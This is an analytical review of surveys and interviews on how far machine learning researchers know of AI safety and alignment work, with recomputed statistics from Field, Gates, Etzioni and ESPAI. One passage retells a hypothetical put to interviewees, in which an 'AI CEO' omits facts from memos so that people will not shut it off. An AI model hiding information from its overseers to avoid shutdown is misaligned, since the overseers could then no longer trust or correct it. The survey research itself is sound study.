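Field quotes Roman Yampolskiy's argument that expertise in one branch of AI does not make a person an expert in AI safety. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, supervised Field's master's thesis, according to IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*. The survey groups its nine statements by his classification of objections to AI safety. Field used the language model Claude to extract objections that researchers had raised in 42 of Gates's interviews, and drew the statements from these.

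The main evidence is that people more familiar with instrumental convergence were slightly less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are "generally overstated". The correlation was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Judging by the significance tests in the paper's appendix, roughly 80 people answered these questions, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.01 to −0.43.

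It is also one of 15 correlations in the same chart, and others are weaker. Familiarity with the alignment problem had almost no relation to any of the opinions. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of only 0.09 with agreement that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. (The stars that mark statistical significance in the chart seem to follow the size of each correlation instead. A correlation of 0.1 gets a star, although in a sample of 80 one at least that large would turn up by chance more than a third of the time.)

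The safety researchers could have produced most of the −0.23 by themselves. Seven of them seem to have rated the statements, since their average ratings are all whole numbers of sevenths. They knew the vocabulary and rejected the idea that the risks are overstated, with a mean of 1.57, against about 3.3 for everyone else. Suppose that familiarity had no relation to opinion within either group. The correlation in the whole sample would still be

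*r* = −*q*(1 − *q*) × (*d*₁/*s*₁) × (*d*₂/*s*₂),

where *q* is the safety researchers' share of the sample (about 0.09), *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the gaps between the two groups in familiarity and in agreement, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations. Field gives 1.19 for *s*₂, and the familiarity figures suggest about 1.3 for *s*₁. If the safety researchers' average familiarity was somewhere between "Know a fair amount" and "Know it well", *r* comes out between −0.16 and −0.26. In other words, the correlation could have arisen because seven people work on AI safety for a living, and it may reveal nothing about the other seventy or so. The paper has no correlations with the safety researchers left out.

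Field's percentage comparisons look more striking but involve very few people. Of those who knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well, 29% believed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, against 41% of the rest. In a sample of 80, the better-informed group would have about 17 members, so 29% is five people, and two more with that belief would have closed the gap. The difference was larger for scalable oversight, where 15% of those who knew the term thought that people can always just turn off an AI that misbehaves, against 41% of the others. But that group was only slightly bigger, and it must also have included most of the safety researchers.

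Familiarity with Markov random fields, a term from outside AI safety, had a correlation of 0.28 with the belief that AGI (AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists) is too far away to worry about. That is slightly stronger than the result for instrumental convergence. Learning about Markov random fields almost certainly doesn't make people complacent. The more likely explanation is that researchers with a certain kind of training tend both to know the term and to hold that opinion. Familiarity with safety terms may be correlated with opinions for a similar reason.

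### The reading experiment

Field ran a small experiment, which can separate cause from association better than a correlation can. Respondents rated the nine statements, read one of four passages chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Three warned about dangerous technology: a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, a vivid account of the near future by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and an older essay by computer scientist Bill Joy that is mostly about other technologies. The fourth was Knight's article, which served as a baseline because it is about AI but leaves out AGI and human extinction.

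Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little for Field to conclude that any of the passages had an effect. If sceptics were unconvinced mainly because they hadn't heard the arguments, a clear summary by a leading AI researcher should sway at least some of them.

However, the experiment was too small to be strong evidence against the theory. With 87 people and four passages, each passage had about 22 readers. Ratings of the statement that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks had a standard deviation of 1.13 points. If a person's ratings before and after reading had a correlation of 0.8, a passage would have needed to move its readers about 0.6 points further than the baseline article did to have an 80% chance of producing a significant result. That would be a large effect for five minutes' reading. Field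 interprets the lack of movement as a sign that people hold robust worldviews, but groups of 22 would probably have shown no clear movement whether or not they do.

Some of the written comments are more informative because their writers had just read an argument and gave reasons for rejecting it. One complained that the passage's author had extrapolated naively from a set of data points, and said the same reasoning, applied to computer chips, would predict transistors smaller than the smallest meaningful length in physics. Another saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Field selected these comments for publication, so we can't tell from them how common such reasons were.

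### Concern may come before reading

The weak correlation could also arise because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. A public event at Harvard illustrates how strong this kind of selection can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience's answers with those of the AI researchers in the 2023 ESPAI. Before the event, the audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was 50.5%, against 16.2% among the researchers. Part of the gap may come from changes to the question and the two years between the surveys, but the people who chose to attend were clearly not a representative sample of any wider group.

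Lack of interest can also keep researchers from learning technical terms. The forum essay *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* describes most people in machine learning as having no firm view that advanced AI will go well, only a vague assumption that things will turn out fine unless they see overwhelming evidence otherwise. A researcher with that assumption has little reason to look up "instrumental convergence", so their unfamiliarity with the term would result from their lack of concern.

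Many people also know the vocabulary and remain unconvinced. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) cites philosophers who accept that some means are useful for many goals but doubt how much follows from this. They argue, for example, that agents with different goals will also tend to adopt different intermediate strategies. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) sets out three common objections, including that talk of extinction is a distraction and that people will have opportunities to intervene before a catastrophe. A person can hold either view after reading the whole safety literature. Specialists disagree too. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* and found more disagreement than expected with standard views in the field, such as that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI.

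## Interviews with 97 conference authors in 2022

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, of whom 76% said they had heard of AI safety but only 41% said they had heard of AI alignment. The lower figure better indicates how many knew of research on superintelligence risk, because interviewees used "AI safety" to mean several different things.

### Who took part

According to *Interviews*, the project's web page, Gates picked 92 of the interviewees at random from NeurIPS and ICML submissions in 2021. The other five came from outside recommendations. Most of the 97 worked in universities, 38 were doctoral students, and 57 worked in the United States.

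The invitation did not mention AI safety, but one of its two sample questions was about the largest benefits and risks of AI. The other was about what researchers would like their colleagues to believe. Gates also offered payment, and recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors responded.

At a 5% response rate, 92 interviews would have taken more than 1,800 emails, so non-response bias could be large. Nobody knows whether the researchers who agreed to talk were more likely to have heard of alignment than the others. If 41% of them had, but only 30% of the others, the share among everyone emailed would be 0.05 × 41% + 0.95 × 30%, or about 31%.

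### What came before the question

The interviews took place on Zoom and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates began with general questions about the benefits and risks of AI and what the world would be like in 50 years, then asked whether an AI would ever be able to do the job of a chief executive. Gates then raised two arguments about such an "AI CEO".

In the first scenario, someone tells an AI CEO to maximise profit while trying not to exploit people or run out of money. Gates asked what the interviewee thought of the claim that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this would be dangerous.

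The second describes instrumental convergence without using the term. The AI CEO must get human approval for its big plans by writing a one-page memo. It notices that people shut it off when a memo includes certain facts. Being shut off makes a profit less likely, so it leaves those facts out.

Gates asked about the two labels only after discussing the two arguments. In *Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22* (2022), an anonymised transcript of a 39-minute conversation with a computational neuroscientist, the arguments take up roughly minutes 23 to 30, and the question "Have you heard of AI safety?" follows immediately.

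Asking about the terms late in the interview kept them from influencing what people said about the arguments. But interviewees had just spent several minutes on the dangers of advanced AI, so someone who had never heard the phrase "AI safety" could easily guess its meaning and say yes. This probably makes the 76% a little too high. "AI alignment" is harder to guess. Gates had talked about getting an AI to be "aligned" with people five minutes before asking about the term, but the neuroscientist still answered, "No, I don't know what that is."

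### The numbers behind the percentages

Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang did most of the work of tagging the transcripts by what people had said. Gates helped and made occasional corrections but did not check every tag. Neither worked blind. For the two questions about awareness, Gates also went through the transcripts and sorted each person's answer into yes or no.

The project published percentages and correlations for these answers without the counts, but the counts can be worked out. When *n* people answer two yes-or-no questions, the correlation between their answers is

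*r* = (*nx* − *ab*) / √(*ab*(*n* − *a*)(*n* − *b*)),

where *a* and *b* are the numbers who said yes to each question and *x* is the number who said yes to both. Gates sorted 96 people on both questions, and the published correlation is 0.4105. Of the counts that would round to 76% and 41%, only 74 for safety and 40 for alignment, with 39 people in both groups, give that value.

| | Had heard of AI alignment | Had not | Total |
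| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had heard of AI safety | 39 | 35 | 74 |
| Had not | 1 | 21 | 22 |
| Total | 40 | 56 | 96 |

The published percentages are therefore out of all 97 interviewees, which counts the one person without a yes or no as having heard of neither term. Dividing by 96 instead gives 77% and 42%. In the table, 21 people (22%) had heard of neither term, a figure the project did not publish.

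The project recorded only one interviewee as having heard of alignment but not safety. This is mostly because it treated alignment as part of safety, so it nearly always counted people who had heard of alignment as having heard of safety too.

The original tags contain a response to the question about AI safety from only 87 people, but 96 were counted as a yes or a no. Gates presumably judged the other nine by something else they had said. If all nine were counted as a yes, 65 of the remaining 87 (75%) had heard of AI safety. If all nine were counted as a no, 74 of the 87 (85%) had. For AI alignment, only three people were counted without a tagged response, so the same calculation gives a range of 40% to 43%.

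Sampling error matters more. For a share *p* of *n* people, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 97 people, that is about 9 percentage points for safety and 10 for alignment, so the ranges are roughly 67% to 85% and 31% to 51%. It's quite possible that half of the conference authors willing to talk had heard of alignment, or that fewer than a third had.

### Why some summaries have 39%

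In a talk at Stanford that June, Gates (2022) said that about 39% of interviewees had heard of alignment. The talk covered the main academic study's 86 interviews, held between 2 February and 4 March. The final analysis added 11 more, six with conference authors and the five with recommended researchers.

Gates wrote in a comment under *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that those five had thought about alignment "uncommonly much", which was unsurprising because they had been chosen as useful people to ask about safety. If all five had heard of alignment, 35 of the other 91 people (38%) had. That is a fairer figure for conference authors than 41%, though the difference is much smaller than the sampling error.

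A questioner at the talk asked Gates about the 25% of researchers who were not aware of the alignment problem, but a note in the transcript corrects this to 61%. The share who had not heard of AI safety was about a quarter.

### What people meant by "AI safety"

People who said they had heard of AI safety then had to say what the term meant to them, so these interviews are more informative than the 2019 slider. The neuroscientist hesitated before saying yes and called it "closely related to AI ethics". They said it would mainly be a set of algorithms or protocols for making sure that a system does what it is supposed to and behaves safely in a variety of circumstances. They asked Gates whether that was correct, and Gates replied that there was no one definition and that the field was sprawling.

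This person counts towards the 76% but not the 41%. Yet their description of safety was very close to one of the definitions of alignment that Gates gave a moment later: making sure that an AI's behaviour matches its designers' intentions. They had also agreed completely that highly intelligent systems would fail to optimise exactly what people intended, and had compared the memo story to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. They knew the worry from fiction and could describe the aim of the research, but had not heard the name its researchers used.

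Another interviewee, a statistics professor, had already spent several hundred hours on AI safety research and was glad that a small community of serious people was working on the problem. The professor complained that, as the subject became mainstream, people were deliberately conflating it with "making a robot nanny that won't hurt your kid", and feared that a big institute for AI safety would turn out to be all about self-driving cars.

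The 76% counts a yes to the safety question from someone like the neuroscientist the same as a yes from someone like the professor. Other parts of the interviews suggest that the professor was the exception. Gates said in the talk that very few interviewees had known the details of the two arguments, which were often quite new to them. People who had heard of alignment couldn't necessarily define it either. Some had seen it mentioned on Twitter, and others had a colleague who worked on it.

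Before presenting either argument, the interviewers asked each person what worried them most about AI. People's answers included fairness and bias, privacy, surveillance, manipulation through social media, military uses and systems that are easy to fool. The neuroscientist named surveillance and military targeting, and a few minutes later said that climate change, a pandemic or nuclear war was much more likely than AI to make society collapse.

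A few interviewees showed, without being prompted, that they had come across writing on superintelligence. At least six mentioned paperclips, alluding to Bostrom's example of an AI that is told to make paperclips and uses up everything within reach to make them. There may have been more, because Huang and Gates did not tag such remarks systematically.

Misunderstandings about alignment were common enough to get their own tag. Interviewees had just heard two arguments about an AI that outwits its owners when Gates asked whether they would work on long-term safety. Some said they already did, meaning research on present-day problems such as robustness, privacy or fairness. A later analysis, *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022), added that some interviewees took alignment to mean ethics.

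In the 2019 survey, 97% of respondents claimed some familiarity with AI safety research, about 20 points more than the share of Gates's interviewees who had heard of it. The gap is more likely due to the broad definition that the 2019 respondents had just read than to a fall in awareness, since the field kept growing. Gates's interviewees had to rely on their own idea of the term, and nearly a quarter had none.

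### Whether the interviewer affected the answers

Gates was not a neutral interviewer. In the Stanford talk, Gates said there was a very good possibility of dying early because of AI as capable as people. They later founded Arkose, a nonprofit that supports machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, according to the staff profile *Vael Gates*. The interviews were also partly debates, in which Gates explained the arguments and often answered objections.

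Interviewees did not necessarily know any of this when they answered. The neuroscientist asked about the interview's purpose only in the last two minutes. Gates then explained that they belonged to the AI alignment community but weren't working directly on the problem.

Politeness is a more likely source of error. An expert who has spent half an hour discussing AI with a Stanford postdoc may not want to admit that they have never heard of AI safety. The phrase is also made of two ordinary words, so people can say yes without feeling dishonest. But 56 people said they had not heard of AI alignment, and anyone who falsely claimed to have heard of AI safety then had to define it. Politeness probably added no more than a few percentage points to either figure.

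The sorting of answers into yes and no is harder to judge. Gates did it alone, knew the project's purpose, and had reason to prefer a low figure, since it would show how much outreach remained to be done. Nothing suggests that Gates sorted unfairly, and readers can check most of the answers themselves. The post announcing the *“AI Risk Discussions” website* offers 83 anonymised transcripts on the site, which Gates and the team hoped people would forward to technical AI researchers.

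Gates did not ask everyone every question. This hardly affects the awareness figures, which cover all but one of the interviewees, but it matters more for the figures on willingness to work on alignment. Gates tended to skip that question with people who thought very capable AI would never arrive or who had rejected the arguments, to avoid annoying them. Thirteen of the 55 people with an answer (24%) were potentially interested, and three others were already doing such research. The percentage interested would almost certainly have been lower if Gates had asked all 97.

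### Accepting the argument without having heard of the field

Of the 97 interviewees, 55 said at some point that the first argument was valid. They included 30 of the 56 who had never heard of alignment. Interviewees who had heard of it were only slightly more likely to accept the argument.

Many researchers who didn't know this research agreed with its starting point as soon as somebody explained it, which bears on Field's suggestion that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. They may have agreed partly because they knew the problem from their own work, where systems often score well on a measured objective without doing what anyone wanted. A survey of opinions is therefore a poor substitute for asking whether people have heard of the field.

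Not everyone who agreed with the argument did so consistently. The figure of 55 includes anyone who called the argument valid at any point, even if they also called it invalid. Since 58 people called it invalid at least once and only 95 gave any response, at least 18 must have said both.

### Five months later

On 29 July 2022, Gates emailed the 86 people from the main study three yes-or-no questions: whether they gave permission to publish their transcript, whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and whether it had caused them to take any new actions in their work. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51%) reported a lasting effect and 12 (15%) reported a new action.

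The 95% reply rate is very high, especially given that most of the interviewees' colleagues had ignored the first email. Missing answers therefore can't have distorted the result much. Even if all four people who didn't reply had felt no effect, the share who felt one would still be 49%.

Gates admitted that it was hard to know what people counted as a new action or a lasting effect, although some of their comments suggested that the question about beliefs had measured something meaningful. That question did not specify the direction of the change, so someone who became more convinced that the danger was exaggerated could truthfully answer yes. People who had accepted the first argument were in fact less likely to report a lasting effect (21 of 47) than everyone else (21 of 35).

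Politeness probably matters more here than it did for the awareness questions. By July some interviewees knew that Gates cared about the subject, and it is a little rude to say that a conversation had no effect. Gates was aware of this during the interviews. When the neuroscientist said they had enjoyed the interview, Gates asked whether people who said so were lying. The neuroscientist insisted that they liked talking about long-term impacts, which don't come up from day to day, and that they would have done it unpaid. They had also just said, quite comfortably, that the interview had not changed their mind about anything.

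During the interviews, 24 people said they had changed their mind about something. That is 25% of all 97 interviewees. It is 41% of the 58 with a recorded answer, but Gates usually avoided asking people who seemed unlikely to say yes, and asked explicitly only in later interviews. The 24 were more likely than the others to report a lasting effect in July.

Almost all of the new actions came from people who had not heard of alignment. Among the 81 people with both answers, the published correlation between having heard of alignment and taking a new action is −0.238. The formula above gives that value if 10 of the 50 people who had not heard of alignment took a new action, as did 1 of the 31 who had. This makes sense, since people who already know an argument have less reason to act on hearing it again. But the numbers are small, and the project calculated many other correlations.

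Eleven of the people who had said they might be interested in alignment research answered the July email. Oddly, none of them reported doing anything new. This may be due to chance, since even if each had had the same 15% chance of acting as the sample as a whole, there would have been about a one in six chance that none of them acted.

The 51% is hard to compare with the result of Field's reading experiment, in which a short text barely changed anyone's ratings. Field had people rate the same statements before and after reading, whereas Gates asked interviewees to judge whether they had been affected. Gates also had no comparison group. An hour of conversation may well affect people more than five minutes of reading, but neither study can establish how much more.

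### Before ChatGPT

The interviews took place about eight months before the release of ChatGPT, and Gates used GPT-3 as the example of impressive current AI. They all came before several notable systems released in April and May 2022, including the image generator DALL-E 2 and Gato, a single network that could play video games, write captions and control a robot arm. The 41% measures how well known the field was when a conference author could still ignore large language models.

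Later studies asked slightly different questions. McLean described the 17 interviews of 2024 as similar to Gates's, but the interviewees were AI safety experts, who had all heard of the field. Field's survey is a closer comparison. About two-thirds of its respondents knew at least a little about "the AI alignment problem" in 2024, or about 64% if the eight safety researchers are excluded. Knowing a little about something requires more than having heard of it, so awareness of the term probably rose a good deal in two and a half years. The size of the rise is uncertain because Field and Gates recruited people in different ways.

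## The people, organisations and texts researchers connect with the field

None of the large surveys described so far asked researchers to name a person or an organisation working on superintelligence risk, so the evidence on names is indirect. In 2016 a pollster mentioned Nick Bostrom to senior AI researchers without saying who he was, assuming they would know. Most researchers probably know Stuart Russell for his textbook, and OpenAI and DeepMind for the systems they have built, rather than for work on superintelligence risk. There is almost no evidence on whether researchers have heard of MIRI, the institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded.

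Even if a survey asked researchers directly whom they connect with the field, a blank answer would not prove that a researcher had never come across Bostrom's work. Someone could remember the paperclip thought experiment and forget who wrote it.

### A poll that mentioned Bostrom

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought news coverage exaggerated the long-term dangers of AI and blamed Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He complained that Bostrom's main evidence on when human-level AI would arrive came from surveys of researchers. Bostrom ran the best known of these surveys with the philosopher Vincent Müller. Of the people invited from a conference on human-level AI, 64% replied, compared with 31% of all invitees. The blog Slate Star Codex later said that Bostrom had oversampled experts at "weird futurist conferences".

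Etzioni polled a more conventional group, the Fellows of AAAI, the main American AI society. The society elects Fellows who have usually contributed to the field for at least ten years. In March 2016 it sent 193 of them an anonymous poll on his behalf, and 80 (41%) answered, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. The only question was when we would achieve superintelligence, defined with a citation to Bostrom's book as "an intellect that is much smarter than the best human brains".

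| Answer | Fellows | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the next 10 years | 0 | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 6 | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 54 | 67.5% |
| Never | 20 | 25% |

We can't tell from these answers how many Fellows had heard of Bostrom, because they could answer using only the definition they were given. At least one had a firm opinion of him, since Etzioni's article on the poll quoted an anonymous Fellow who compared him to Donald Trump. Etzioni later apologised to Bostrom for printing the quote. The Fellow could have formed that opinion from newspaper articles without reading Bostrom's book.

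Etzioni concluded from a poll that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell replied, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, that he had asked only when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat. He had then treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable future. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, so Etzioni had in effect counted one of the best-known people warning about the risk as someone who saw none.

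They also argued that the poll agreed with Bostrom's data. More than half of Bostrom's respondents had said it would take more than 25 years for the chance of human-level AI to reach 50%, so one would expect most Fellows to say that superintelligence was more than 25 years away. Bostrom had in fact asked about danger, and more than half of the most-cited AI researchers who answered him saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

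Dafoe and Russell seem to me right about this in substance.

 The poll is evidence about timing, and a person who expects superintelligence in 2060 may still want people to prepare for it.

Etzioni conceded in his published response that the media had misrepresented the implications of Bostrom's work. Bostrom had written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near. A researcher who had heard of him through the news could therefore know his name but wrongly believe he had claimed that superintelligence was about to arrive.

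### Russell's name in a survey question

AI Impacts also named Russell when it presented the argument about badly chosen goals in its ESPAI survey. It reported that two-thirds of respondents in 2016 called the problem he described at least moderately important, and that a third thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems in the field.

Russell was a sensible choice because AI Impacts needed a statement of the argument short enough for a questionnaire, and his fits in a few sentences. He is also a computer scientist, which makes his statement harder for other computer scientists to dismiss as philosophy or science fiction.

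AI Impacts supplied both Russell's name and the argument, so the ratings don't show who already knew either. People who knew Russell only from his textbook recognised his name but were learning of his connection with superintelligence for the first time.

Russell's name may also have raised the ratings. AI Impacts could have tested this by showing a random half of the respondents the same passage without his name. A difference between the halves would show that Russell's reputation affected the ratings, but not whether respondents already associated him with AI risk.

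### OpenAI and DeepMind as builders of AI

In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues asked researchers to suppose that various organisations could strongly shape advanced AI, and to rate how much they would trust each one to do so in the public interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Each respondent saw five organisations, picked at random from a list of governments, armed forces, international bodies, technology companies and scientific associations.

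OpenAI got a mean trust score of 1.50, the highest of any company, and DeepMind got 1.37. The Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, academics and campaign groups, got 1.89. The list included no institute devoted to long-term risk, such as MIRI or Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. This was probably deliberate, since several of the survey team worked at Bostrom's institute, including Allan Dafoe, Russell's co-author in the reply to Etzioni. It would have been awkward to ask people how much they trusted the organisation surveying them.

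Trust is a poor measure of recognition. The Partnership was the most trusted of these three organisations, but it was also the only one that the questionnaire described. Some respondents may have trusted it just because they liked the idea of a consortium that includes academics and civil society.

Respondents could also choose "I don't know". For an obscure organisation, the share who did so would have roughly indicated how many people had never heard of it. But the team replaced these answers with an average when it calculated the means, so the means don't show how many there were.

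A researcher could have known of OpenAI in 2019 without knowing that anyone there worked on alignment. The company was already famous for its language models, and two of Gates's interviews from 2022 suggest that researchers thought of such companies mainly as builders of powerful systems. Gates didn't ask interviewees for names, so these transcripts are better evidence of how names come up than of how often they do.

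About eight minutes into *Interview with cvgig*, Gates asked the neuroscientist who had not heard of AI alignment whether simply scaling up current methods might lead to general AI. The neuroscientist brought up Elon Musk as an example of a rich man who puts a lot of money into a technology, sees things keep happening and is happy with that. The neuroscientist mentioned him as an optimist about progress, although Musk had been warning about AI for years by then and is often the first person people mention when they talk about fear of it.

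Gates later brought up DeepMind and OpenAI, which the neuroscientist had not mentioned, as organisations trying to build very capable AI. The neuroscientist responded by praising AlphaGo and AlphaStar, DeepMind's programs for playing Go and the computer game StarCraft.

David Duvenaud, a machine learning professor at Toronto, knew far more of the field. In *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022), he said his worries differed from Eliezer Yudkowsky's in that he also feared ordinary governments and institutions could trap humanity in a permanent dictatorship, with or without AI. He said he had read a lot by the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch, and he cited the economist Robin Hanson on what might happen if civilisation spread through space.

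Duvenaud called himself "a hanger-on to the AI safety world", so his knowledge doesn't show what a typical conference author knew. But he mentioned DeepMind and OpenAI for the same reason the neuroscientist did, to explain that he preferred research that didn't need engineering on their scale.

### Whether a logo made any difference

If many researchers recognised MIRI and had feelings about it, its logo on an invitation might change how many of them replied. Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, tried something close to this in 2022. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she sent some invitations with different combinations of logos and affiliations from Oxford University, the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and AI Impacts, and others with none.

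Every combination of logos that Grace tried got a response rate of 8% to 9%. The final rate, after several reminders, was about 17%. Response rates varied more with the stated affiliations, but in no sensible pattern. Naming Oxford alone got an especially high rate, while naming Oxford together with its Future of Humanity Institute got an especially low one. Grace attributed this to chance.

She was trying to get more replies rather than run a careful experiment. She sent small batches, changed other parts of the email between them, and concentrated on whatever seemed to be working. She thinks she would have noticed if the MIRI or AI Impacts logo had attracted many more people. This is useful reassurance about bias in ESPAI, which is why she reported it.

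The similar response rates are much weaker evidence about whether researchers recognised MIRI. Rates would be similar if hardly anyone knew MIRI, if people knew it but didn't care, or if it attracted some people and put off as many others.

The numbers were also too small to detect a moderate effect. Suppose that 8.5% of researchers reply to an invitation without a logo, that a fifth of them recognise MIRI, and that those who do are half as likely again to reply when they see its logo. The response rate with the logo would be

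0.8 × 8.5% + 0.2 × 12.75% = 9.35%.

Grace would have needed roughly 17,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, but the whole 2022 survey went to about 4,300. A fifth of machine learning researchers could therefore have known MIRI and come to like it without a detectable effect on these figures.

In the 2024 survey, four respondents wrote "Katja" in their comments, and two of them said they were familiar with Katja Grace. Others may have known her without saying so.

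### Which texts researchers liked

After the 2022 interviews, Gates and the machine learning researcher Collin Burns ran a pilot study of introductory material on AI safety. They randomly sampled researchers who had published at the 2021 NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR conferences, and about 28 of them went through eight short texts and talks. The participants rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. The table gives each item's approximate rank, with a range where Gates and Burns grouped several together.

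| Author and text | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jacob Steinhardt, *More is Different for AI* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vael Gates, talk on the 2022 interviews | 2 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Sam Bowman, *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* | 3–5 | 2–5 | 3 |
| John Schulman, *Frequent arguments about alignment* | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
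| Paul Christiano, *Current work in AI Alignment* | 6–7 | not given | 4–7 |
| Ajeya Cotra, *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* | 6–7 | 6–7 | 4–7 |
| Joe Carlsmith, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* | 8 | 6–7 | 8 |

Steinhardt came first on every measure, and Cotra and Carlsmith came last overall. Cotra's essay did better on information, where readers ranked it level with Russell's, than on the other two measures. With so few readers, small differences in rank mean little. Everyone also read the texts in a set order, which may have affected their reactions to the later ones.

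None of the three ratings measured whether readers had already heard of the writer. A reader could have first come across Steinhardt in the study and liked him best, or could have known Carlsmith's argument for years and still found it unconvincing.

Reputation may still have affected the ratings. Several readers commented that they wanted to hear from AI researchers and disliked philosophical approaches. Steinhardt, Bowman and Schulman all worked in machine learning, while Carlsmith is a philosopher and Cotra worked for a foundation. When Gates and Burns published the results, one commenter suggested repeating the study with the authors' names swapped, which would separate the effect of the name from the effect of the text.

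But reputation can't be the whole explanation, because Christiano, who had led a team at OpenAI, finished near the bottom, while Gates, who was not an AI researcher, finished near the top. Readers may have been kind to Gates because Gates had been emailing them and was named throughout the survey, but Gates thought they had been quite willing to criticise.

The subject of the texts probably mattered at least as much. Steinhardt's extract is mainly about how AI systems change qualitatively as they grow, and only the last of its four posts says much about the dangers. Carlsmith's talk is entirely about existential risk, and a focus on existential risk was another common complaint among readers. The ranking may reflect how much of the argument researchers were happy to read more than who could persuade them.

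Organisers were often recommending other kinds of writing. When Gates presented the interviews at Stanford in 2022, the announcement from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, included these suggestions:

- an article by the journalist Kelsey Piper
- Russell's *Human Compatible*
- *The Alignment Problem* by the writer Brian Christian
- *The Precipice*, a book on existential risks by the philosopher Toby Ord

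Russell was the only AI researcher among the four.

### Newer and more famous names

Bostrom told The Spectator that when he began writing *Superintelligence*, almost nobody was thinking about the issues it covers except "science fiction authors and a couple of random people on the internet". That somewhat understates the work that organisations, including his own, were already doing. He added that all the leading AI companies now have safety teams. A researcher entering the field today could easily learn about alignment from a company's paper without coming across the institutes that began the work.

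In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most celebrated scientists in machine learning, also became prominent among those warning about the risk. They have probably overtaken Bostrom and Yudkowsky as the names researchers think of first, but none of the evidence on names described here, which dates from 2016 to 2024, measures such a change.

Nearly every machine learning researcher knows the newer names, Hinton and Bengio, for their work on neural networks, just as an earlier generation knew Russell for his textbook. Recognising the names therefore doesn't show that a researcher has heard of research on superintelligence risk. A useful survey would have to ask what researchers think Hinton and Bengio are worried about.

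## Differences by subfield, seniority, workplace and country

The clearest differences in awareness are between subfields. Among the researchers Gates interviewed in early 2022, 14 of the 20 who worked on reinforcement learning had heard of AI alignment, compared with 2 of the 13 who worked on optimisation. Senior researchers were also more likely to have heard of it than junior ones. In the 2019 survey, people with American undergraduate degrees rated themselves more familiar with AI safety research than people with Chinese ones, but the difference was only just larger than sampling error. There is no good evidence of a difference between academia and industry.

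All of these comparisons rest on small groups. Researchers who work in China are almost absent from the data.

### Country

Zhang and colleagues published the mean score on their familiarity slider, which ran from 0 to 4, for several groups of respondents.

| Group | People | Mean | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First degree from the US | 56 | 2.48 | 0.15 |
| First degree from China | 42 | 1.98 | 0.17 |
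| First degree from North America | 64 | 2.45 | 0.14 |
| First degree from Europe | 69 | 2.12 | 0.12 |
| First degree from Asia | 98 | 2.16 | 0.11 |
| Works in academia | 217 | 2.22 | 0.07 |
| Works in industry | 77 | 2.31 | 0.11 |

The gap between American and Chinese degrees is 2.48 − 1.98 = 0.50. Its standard error is √(0.15² + 0.17²), or about 0.23, so the 95% confidence interval is 0.06 to 0.94. The gap is probably real, but it could be tiny. It is also the largest gap between any two groups in the table, and the largest of several noisy differences tends to be an overestimate.

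The low score seems to be particular to the 42 people with Chinese degrees. The other 56 people with Asian degrees have a mean of (98 × 2.16 − 42 × 1.98) / 56 = 2.30, slightly above the 2.24 for all respondents.

Some of the gap could come from how people use rating scales, if those educated in China tend to choose lower numbers on any question. Zhang's team found some evidence against this: people with Chinese degrees reported more trust in both Western and Chinese technology companies than people with American degrees did. But they could still be more modest when rating their own expertise. The slider also measured familiarity with AI safety in the broad sense, so even a real gap might be in knowledge of robustness or interpretability rather than superintelligence.

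A first degree from China is a poor guide to where someone works. Gates's interviewees included 11 people with first degrees from China but only 4 who worked there. Zhang's team showed questions about the American and Chinese militaries only to people who did research in one of those two countries, and 116 of the 126 ratings came from researchers in the US. Neither study published a figure for researchers working in China, and the samples were too small for one to mean much. The later surveys described so far don't provide one either, so they don't show how many researchers in China had heard of this work in 2019 or how many have in 2026.

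Researchers' opinions about AI risk are a poor substitute for missing data on their awareness of the research. In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues found that respondents with first degrees from Asia gave a median probability of 10% to human extinction or a similar disaster from AI, compared with 5% for those from North America and Europe. Yet in 2019, researchers educated in Asia had rated themselves less familiar with AI safety than North Americans had.

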